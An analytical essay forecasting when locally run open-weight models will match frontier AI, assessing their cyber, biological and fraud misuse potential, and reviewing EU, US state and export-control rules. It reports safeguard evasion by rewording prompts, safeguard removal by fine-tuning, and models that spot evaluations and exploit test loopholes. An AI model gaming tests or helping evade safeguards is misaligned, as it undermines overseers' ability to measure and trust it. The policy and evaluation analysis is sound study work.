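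Pateder also expects models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos to be widespread by 2029, but asks when they will fit on ordinary laptops with different amounts of memory. For a laptop with half the memory of a gaming card, the model has to halve in size once more, which adds 3.5 to 5.4 months. His dates are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

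Extrapolating the lag gives a much earlier date. If local models keep matching the frontier's scores after 6 to 12 months, one will match Fable 5, released in June 2026, between December 2026 and June 2027. This method ignores model size. Its estimate would be too early if Fable 5 is much larger than the frontier models that local ones have matched before, or if its advantage lies in long tasks that the benchmarks barely cover.

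Within about two months, Qwen3.8 27B nearly met Osman's forecast on one index, scoring one point below GLM-5.2. Taken literally, that score would mean density rose almost 30-fold over the summer. More likely, the index misses some of what the extra parameters provide, and the smaller model was better trained for this kind of test. Local models may therefore match Fable 5's benchmark scores in 2027, but 2028 or 2029 is a more reasonable guess for when they will match its reliability in long work.

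None of these methods can detect a ceiling. If the number of parameters needed for a given capability kept halving every 3.5 months, a model with one million parameters would match today's trillion-parameter models in under six years. A model that small could not hold even a small fraction of their facts, so the trend has to end for factual knowledge. Chen also expects some kind of limit. The formula does not show when progress in reasoning will slow.

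### What could stall the trend

Expensive memory makes the lag longer for people on a fixed budget. An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 when Epoch AI made its measurement and about $6,500 by November 2026. Tao of Mac (2026) describes a growing rift between people who bought hardware in time, or can afford it now, and those who can't. A buyer who can afford only half as much memory has to wait a few more months, until equally capable models are half the size. Prices would therefore have to keep rising quickly to cancel out the progress in models.

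A halt in open releases would do more damage. Home users depend on a few companies that spend heavily on training models and then give the weights away. If they all stopped, the lag would grow by almost a month every month. Hobbyists and smaller companies could still improve existing models, as DeepReinforce did when it built its Ornith coding models on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but they couldn't easily do the original training themselves. Osman argues that businesses will have to help fund open models for the supply to last.

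Companies have so far kept releasing open-weight models. In August 2026 Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B. But in May Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7-Plus, one of its strongest models, so it isn't firmly committed to openness.

New methods at the frontier can also reopen the gap. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough, such as reasoning models in 2024, and the others take time to copy it. They found that open-weight models of any size took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and about 5 to 6 months to match the first strong agents. They see the lag halving with each cycle, but this pattern rests on only three cycles and on their choice of models and tests.

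The next advance may be harder to match on a home computer if it depends on far more computation per task. *Intelligence Per Watt* found that data-centre hardware achieved 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when processing requests in batches of 64 as when processing them one at a time. Artificial Analysis's latest test run of Qwen3.8 27B produced 128 million tokens, which would take a laptop 74 days at 20 tokens per second. According to Epoch AI, the average response length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year in 2025, while the top MacBook Pro's memory bandwidth rose by about half over three generations.

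Training can reduce this disadvantage by teaching a model to do without the extra reasoning. Qwen3.8 27B scored 35 with reasoning turned off, only three points below its predecessor's score four months earlier with reasoning on. But if an advance requires hundreds of agents working in parallel, a single home computer would not be able to run it until far fewer agents could do the same work.

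## How close are local models to dangerous capability?

Local models can already write convincing scams and propaganda, and some can recognise a serious software flaw when shown the right piece of code. Completing a multi-step cyberattack is much harder. The open-weight models that come closest need data-centre hardware, and nobody seems to have published a test in which a model on a home computer came as close. It is harder to judge how much a local model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that also depends on the user's laboratory skills.

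### What counts as dangerous

How capable a model must be to be dangerous depends on the task and on who is using it. Fluent, personalised emails are enough for fraud, while breaking into a well-defended network takes skills that few people have. A model can create new attackers by giving beginners professional abilities, or make existing attackers faster by saving professionals time.

AI companies set their own thresholds. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). One approach is an if-then commitment, under which a company adds safeguards to a model or holds it back if tests show that it has a certain ability. Most such commitments are voluntary.

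Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. That decision required much less evidence than showing that a model does help. Tests can also miss a real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

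For cyberattacks, the best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic reported that the model found software flaws up to 27 years old and wrote working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. One exploit combined four flaws to break out of a web browser's protections. Anthropic gave a group of partners early access so they could repair important software first.

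The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It grades short tasks by the skill a person would need, from someone with a technical background but little security experience to an expert with more than ten years of it. It also builds simulated company networks and records how many steps of an attack a model completes by itself.

These simulations also partly test autonomous action, since the model has to plan, detect its failures and keep going without help. But the model is following instructions throughout, so the results can't show whether it would act against its user's wishes.

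### Open-weight models in simulated attacks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of the strongest open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The first part used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four skill levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

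The open-weight models did worse on a longer test. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the leading models for cyberattacks.

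GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stay on track over a long task. AISI considers this test weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

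Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

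UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. Most real networks should be harder to attack than the simulated one in the test, which has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route deliberately built for the attacker.

By December, Moonshot had published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June on three new networks with better security, and concludes that open models' lag behind closed ones is broadly unchanged. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly longer lag, using Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks.

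Closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke through its hardest network in every completed run, even though AISI had not planted a route through it.

### What a home computer could do

None of these open-weight models fits on a home computer. At 4 bits per parameter, even the smallest, GLM-5.2, needs about three times the memory of a 128 GB desktop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so it needs about 1,400 GB, eleven times the desktop's memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the newer model "3T-class", or about 3 trillion parameters.

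An attacker could rent the hardware instead. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimates that running a model the size of Mythos would take on the order of 100 data-centre graphics processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. This estimate relies on a guess that Mythos has 8 trillion parameters. The article argues that far fewer people can get access to that much hardware than can download the model's weights.

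It also counts the cost of a whole installation, while a hosting company can share one among many customers, which is how an attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro can cost about a dollar. But anyone who attacks with a hosted model sends the attack through a company that could notice it.

The best available evidence of how a local model would perform is indirect. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, scored within one point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. If its hacking skills were equally close to GLM-5.2's, it would get to around step 11 of The Last Ones. It would probably stop sooner, because small models tend to fall further behind on long tasks.

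Speed would not be much of an obstacle. An agent reads far more tokens than it writes. If it wrote a tenth of its 100 million tokens at 120 tokens per second, the writing would take about 23 hours, not much longer than a human expert would need for the whole attack. Reading the rest would take more time, but an attacker can leave a computer running for days.

The forecasting methods from the previous section give very different dates for a local model that can complete The Last Ones. One method starts from Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would have to halve about 6.5 times to reach 30 billion. At 3.5 to 5.4 months per halving, a model on a gaming card would match Kimi K3 between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The other method starts from Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026, and adds the usual benchmark lag of 6 to 12 months, which gives a date no later than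 April 2027. The later dates seem more likely, since the benchmark lag is based mostly on short questions and this attack has 32 steps.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Two of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous were in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Within days of the announcement, the security firm AISLE argued that small models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave eight models the function that contained each flaw, with some background, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully.

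Four of the eight are small enough to run on hardware that a private person can buy:

| Model | Hardware needed at about 4 bits | FreeBSD flaw | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that correctly passed the repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Gaming card | Recognised | C | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gaming card | Recognised | B+ | – |
| Qwen3 32B | Gaming card | Recognised | F | 2 of 3 |
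| gpt-oss-120b | 128 GB laptop or desktop | Recognised | A+ | 3 of 3 |

The last column comes from a check that Fort added after a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported the flaw in code that no longer had it. A model that raises false alarms is of little use for finding flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Someone has to sort through about 500 false reports to find the real one.

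AISLE also made the task much easier by choosing the function in advance, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in a whole program. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a specialist in penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses), the question about OpenBSD included a hint about the kind of error to look for. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show small models finding and exploiting flaws by themselves, but argues that well-designed software could narrow the search for these models.

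Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much it matters whether a model sees a whole file or only the vulnerable function. Semgrep gave each of five models the whole files and eight attempts per file to find the vulnerability. None of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct explanation. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function every time but made it the main finding only once. When Semgrep supplied only the FreeBSD function, all three closed models recognised the problem in every attempt, and Qwen did so in seven of eight.

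Semgrep did not test any small local models, so we can't tell from its results how much worse they would do. The closed models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also failed on the whole files, which suggests that searching is hard for large models too, at least with a simple prompt. AISLE and Semgrep both have a commercial interest in the answer, since AISLE sells a system for finding and repairing flaws and Semgrep sells code scanners.

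AISLE then tried to automate the narrowing with a scanner. In *System Over Model*, AISLE describes testing the scanner with six models to see whether it could detect known flaws and ignore repaired ones. It calls some of the small open-weight models surprisingly good at this and easy to run locally. According to the penetration tester's essay, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw again using cheap models, but AISLE did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

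The flyingpenguin blog post *Got Local?* collects reports of similar work on consumer hardware. In one, Security Research Labs ran a Qwen3.6 model with about three billion active parameters on a Mac laptop. The model's findings on two commercial programs were comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and the review took less than 90 minutes. However, a cloud model planned the review and combined the results, so the laptop did only part of the work.

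In another report, a researcher used AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card and found the FreeBSD flaw. Adding a check for whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the list of candidates from thirty to five. The report is a polemical blog post against Anthropic and gives these results second-hand, but they fit Fort's argument that the software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. If he is right, better software could make local models more useful to attackers even after the models stopped improving.

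### From a flaw to a whole attack

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an attacker needs an exploit as well as a flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. An open-weight model that matched the trend could therefore still lack the capabilities that made Mythos unusual.

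ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. The benchmark also gives credit for earlier stages, so Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall. GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

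In AISLE's experiment, the small models could discuss whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable and which techniques might work, but AISLE did not ask them to build and run an exploit. None found the method Mythos used to get around a limit on the size of the attack. Several suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort thinks the creative step of finding such a method likely separates Mythos from open-weight models, although giving those models tools might narrow the gap.

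To complete a whole operation, a model also has to recover from setbacks. Irregular, a security company, found that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but never reached a confirmed result. Irregular concludes that the remaining gap to the best closed models lies less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long operations. This suggests that a 30-billion-parameter model would struggle to complete a whole operation, at least for now.

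A human attacker can supply some of that reliability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker had little skill and often gave only vague instructions, leaving the models to research the targets and write the code. When a model gets stuck, a person can restart it or choose an easier target, so the model doesn't have to complete 32 steps in a row.

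Uren believes the same hacker could now get equal results from Qwen 3.6 running locally, but offers no test of this. GLM-5.2, a far larger model, only reached the level of Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network in June 2026. But the attacks were only partly automated and the hacker chose the targets, so a weaker model might have been enough for some attacks. Using a local model also would not have removed much of an obstacle, because the two closed models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past those flags by rewording the requests.

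### Biological weapons

Much of the work of making a biological weapon happens outside a computer. Puri points out that someone whose model could design a virus would still need a laboratory to produce it. Laboratory work also takes practice that written advice can't fully replace. A model's high score on a biology exam is therefore weak evidence that it would help a beginner. It would be much more informative to run a trial that gave some beginners access to a model and others only ordinary search tools, then compared how well they did harmless laboratory work.

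In 2025, companies added safeguards to some closed models that they thought needed extra protection. If local models match the frontier's general benchmark scores after 6 to 12 months, those available at the end of 2026 should score about as well as some of those closed models, but users can remove the safeguards from a local model.

This does not mean that local models have become dangerous in biology. The companies could not rule out that their models would help beginners, but they had not shown that the models did. Two models with equal scores on general tests may also know different amounts about biology. Similarly, AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

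Small models can store fewer facts, which should make them weaker in specialised biology. This offers little protection, because the literature of a single field takes up only a small part of a model's capacity. A skilled group might close part of the gap with specialised training, as the Los Alamos team did for fusion, but a casual user would have to rely on whatever knowledge the developer had left in the model.

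A fraudster with a better model can send more messages, but one successful pathogen could cause a catastrophe. A cautious threshold makes sense here even if most attempts would fail. Puri notes that designing a pathogen might take very little computing power, so limiting how much computation a person can buy might not prevent it.

### Fraud, propaganda and deepfakes

Local models are already capable enough for less severe harms. Puri estimated what hardware an attacker would need from past campaigns, including political bots around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri divided each campaign into the texts, images or audio clips it would require and measured the computation for each item on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre card. Simulations then varied uncertain details such as post length, image resolution and model size.

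Most of the simulated campaigns could run on a single V100 or on Apple's M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop computers. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimates, and Puri says such a cluster would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. A rough calculation for text shows why so little hardware is needed. The Brexit campaign had about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens, which a gaming card running at 120 tokens per second could write in about 12 hours.

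The simulation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns. Puri acknowledges that this is not fully proven, but cites several experiments that support it. In one, open-weight models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. In others, people identified fake images and synthetic voices made by models with fewer than a billion parameters only about 60% of the time. The assumption looks sound for short texts, faces and voices.

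It is less clear whether cheap fakes cause more harm. A propagandist still needs accounts that people follow, and a fraudster needs suitable targets and a way to collect the money. Puri's simulation measures the cost of producing the material, not its effect. A propagandist who matched the number of posts in the Brexit campaign might not match its influence, which is hard to establish.

Small models have nevertheless caused harm. The original DeepNude app used a lightweight image model to make fake nude images of women, and Puri reports that copies of it still contribute to sexual extortion. A density ceiling would not reduce this kind of abuse, because the models people already have are sufficient for it.

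The table compares the hazards. Where there is no direct test of a local model, it gives the nearest available result.

| Hazard | Level that worries experts | Best local result, or nearest substitute | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, propaganda and deepfakes | Convincing fakes in large numbers | Largely reached: people spot fakes from very small models only about 60% of the time (Puri) | Outside the model: accounts, victims and a way to collect money |
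| Finding software flaws | Discovering unknown flaws in whole programs, with few false alarms | gpt-oss-120b explained two known flaws when given the faulty functions (Fort) | Long-task reliability, and reasoning to rule out false alarms |
| Building exploits | Taking full control of well-protected software | No local test; Kimi K3, a server model, did so for 0 of 41 flaws (UK AISI and CAISI) | Reasoning |
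| Attacking a whole network | Completing the attack without human help | No local test; GLM-5.2, a server model, averaged 11 of 32 steps (UK AISI and CAISI) | Long-task reliability |
| Biological weapons | Meaningful help for beginners | No direct measure; EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on general science questions in July 2025 | Facts, and laboratory skill and materials outside the model |
| Autonomous action | Pursuing goals for long periods without human correction | A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 2 of 240 long, repetitive jobs | Long-task reliability |

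## If local models level off, are today's rules enough?

A ceiling would make AI much easier to govern, but the rules in force at the end of 2026 would still leave large gaps. If every dangerous ability needed more memory than a home computer has, governments could regulate the companies that train, publish and host large models, and leave private machines alone. Current laws only partly do this. Most rely on counts of training operations, which are a poor guide to a model's size, and no government can withdraw a large open-weight model once people have copied it.

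Acting at those points is attractive because there is always a company that a government can locate and penalize. A rule for home computers would apply to hundreds of millions of people, almost all of them harmless, and officials could enforce it only by inspecting private disks.

### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose and its developer must document it.

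California's law, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. New York will use nearly the same definition from January 2027, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Cooley. Both states impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

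To see how these laws treat a local model, take a dense model with 30 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming card, and train it on 20 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

| Rule | Threshold | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 36 times the threshold |
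| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 36% of the threshold |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 3.6% of the threshold |

To reach the EU's higher threshold, the developer would have to train this model on about 56 trillion tokens. The longest training run among the Commission's examples of small models used 36 trillion tokens, which would bring this model to only 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model crosses the EU's lower threshold, but a free and open-source licence removes most of the duties that follow. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules don't require anyone to test whether the model can help with hacking or biological weapons.

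If the model learned from a stronger teacher, the total hardly changes. The guidelines leave out the computation that trained the teacher, however large it was. They do count the computation a teacher uses to write private training data, including answers the developer throws away, but writing takes little computation. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to perhaps four billion tokens. Even if R1 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, writing the examples would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.15% of the example's total. If DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for each one it kept, the share would be only 1.5%. If a developer makes the synthetic data public, the guidelines don't count the computation used to write it.

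The guidelines treat pruning more strictly. They include the computation used to train any existing weights that a new model starts from, so a developer who cut a large model down to 30 billion parameters would probably have to count the large model's training. Two equally capable small models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their developers made them differently.

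Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the example model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. Training on fifty examples of 1,000 tokens, repeated ten times, would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one 13-millionth of the threshold. Even the Los Alamos team's training on 17 billion tokens of fusion research took only about 5 × 10²¹ operations. The one-third rule spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it misses the changes that matter most for misuse.

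New York briefly had a rule aimed at small models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, dropped that clause.

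The loss is smaller than it looks. The Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, runs at half its peak speed, so training the example model would take about 2 million chip-hours. Even if the whole run counted as distillation, it would pass $5 million only if a chip cost more than about $2.50 an hour. At the same speed and price, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student would have taken about 430 chip-hours and cost roughly $1,000, so the clause would have missed the kind of distillation that produced the best-known small reasoning models.

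A more basic problem is that training operations don't measure size. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, would also take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. It is far too large for a home computer, but the thresholds don't distinguish it from the dense model that runs on a gaming card. If danger depends on total size, the thresholds could miss some of the most dangerous models.

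Training-compute thresholds also become outdated. If the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year from now. A ceiling on what small models can do wouldn't prevent this, because developers would still find ways to train large ones with less computation.

EU law has a partial remedy. The Commission can use other criteria to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the model then loses the open-source exemption. If tests showed that a small model was dangerous, the Commission could impose duties on its developer, but not on people who had already downloaded it. The Commission describes training computation as an imperfect proxy for capability and has left room to change its approach.

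### Publishing the weights

If there is a ceiling, the most important decision to control would be whether to publish a large model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. California and New York leave that decision to the developer. New York's original act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required an annual independent audit. The amended act dropped both provisions and relies on transparency, as California's does.

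The US government came closer to restricting open weights in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories over alleged theft of US research through distillation. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, responded with a joint letter opposing restrictions on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

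Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on the company's website to reports that officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that the reported ban would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

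A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 fits on a 2 TB portable drive and a 30-billion-parameter model fits on a cheap memory stick. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could implement a ban.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such tests would suit a world with a ceiling on capability density better than counting training operations does. Small models would be exempt or pass easily, and a large mixture-of-experts model would be tested however little compute its training used. Testers would have to try open-weight models with their safeguards removed, since users can remove them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because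 preventing them is in China's interest too.

Closed-model companies would benefit from such scrutiny. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya shares that concern in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* and adds that restrictions won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. But it too recommends regulating by capability and risk rather than by openness alone. The conflict of interest is a better reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the tests than to have no tests.

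Requiring a licence would go further, because developers could not publish a model without one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites aircraft design certification, staged drug approval and rules for preventing nuclear accidents as existing templates. In the US, however, requiring a licence to publish may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Lawyers disagree about how serious that conflict is. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Another article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that language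 models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are models of human expression. If so, restrictions on them would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. There is precedent in US courts, which allowed cities to license films but required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A ceiling would strengthen the government's case. Strict scrutiny requires a rule to restrict no more speech than necessary, and a licence for a handful of very large models is easier to defend than one for every model on Hugging Face.

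An American licence would not bind developers in China, who publish many of the strongest open models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares their approach to Huawei's in telecoms: give the weights away, sell the technology around them and keep control of what users come to depend on. If that is right, China would lose money and influence by holding back its large models, and would probably do it only if it saw them as a danger to itself.

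### Chips and cloud customers

The US can still make large models harder to train elsewhere by controlling advanced chips. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exception. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

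Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's size limit. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

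A cluster of 760 H100s running at half its peak speed could train the 30-billion-parameter example in less than four months, but would need more than eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule is therefore reasonably well aimed at frontier training, but it hardly affects local models.

Export controls on model weights have been short-lived. In January 2025 the US announced controls on the weights of closed models only, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The government soon decided not to enforce the wider package, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights.

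Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A company that hosts its model can still shut off access. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the US. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. This was a crude way to enforce a rule, but no order could have disabled Kimi K3 for all its users, because its weights are public.

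Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, as banks do. The US has mostly imposed these know-your-customer duties case by case, through the terms of export licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, a January 2026 rule allows certain chip sales to China only if the buyer screens for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The Commerce Department has also proposed a general requirement that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify their customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* lists training large AI models among the activities that concern the department.

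These checks would help the police trace attackers and would deter careless ones. They reveal who the customer is but not what the customer is running, and someone with a stolen identity might pass them.

### Limits on distillation

A company can try to stop others from distilling its models by monitoring how customers use them. Amodei considers this important because distillation takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. He argues that distillation lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the best American models despite the chip controls.

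In September 2026 three US security agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

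According to TNW (2026), Amodei concedes that enforcement is hard because a company can often identify the accounts only after much of the distillation has happened. Each account may collect relatively little. If a developer spread four billion tokens over 1,000 accounts, each would collect four million, whereas a single attempt in AISI's simulated network could use 100 million.

Even strict enforcement of limits on distillation would probably do little to hold back local models. Busbridge and colleagues found that the best teacher for a small student model is fairly modest, and developers can now download many strong teachers. DeepSeek used its own R1 to teach its small models, and since R1 is open-weight, anyone else can do the same without an account at an American company. Limits on distillation might widen the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers, but they are unlikely to keep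 small models below the ceiling they would otherwise reach.

### Dangers that a ceiling would leave

A ceiling protects people only from abilities above it. Local models can already produce scams and fake images, so a ceiling would come too late to prevent those. It could more plausibly rule out fully automated attacks on company networks. For biological weapons, there is no direct evidence either way. A government relying on a ceiling would need separate evidence for each hazard and would have to keep testing as the software around the models improved.

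Large open-weight models would remain a problem even if every local model were harmless. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for a home computer, but a criminal can rent servers to run it. At 4 bits per parameter, its predecessor, Kimi K3, would fit on about 20 data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory each, and plenty of ordinary businesses rent that many.

A company that offers such a model as an online service can watch for misuse, but one that rents out bare servers usually can't see what its customers run, and many customers would object if it looked. This seems the most serious gap in the current rules, because the models involved are the open-weight ones that have come closest to completing attacks without help.

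### Lowering the thresholds

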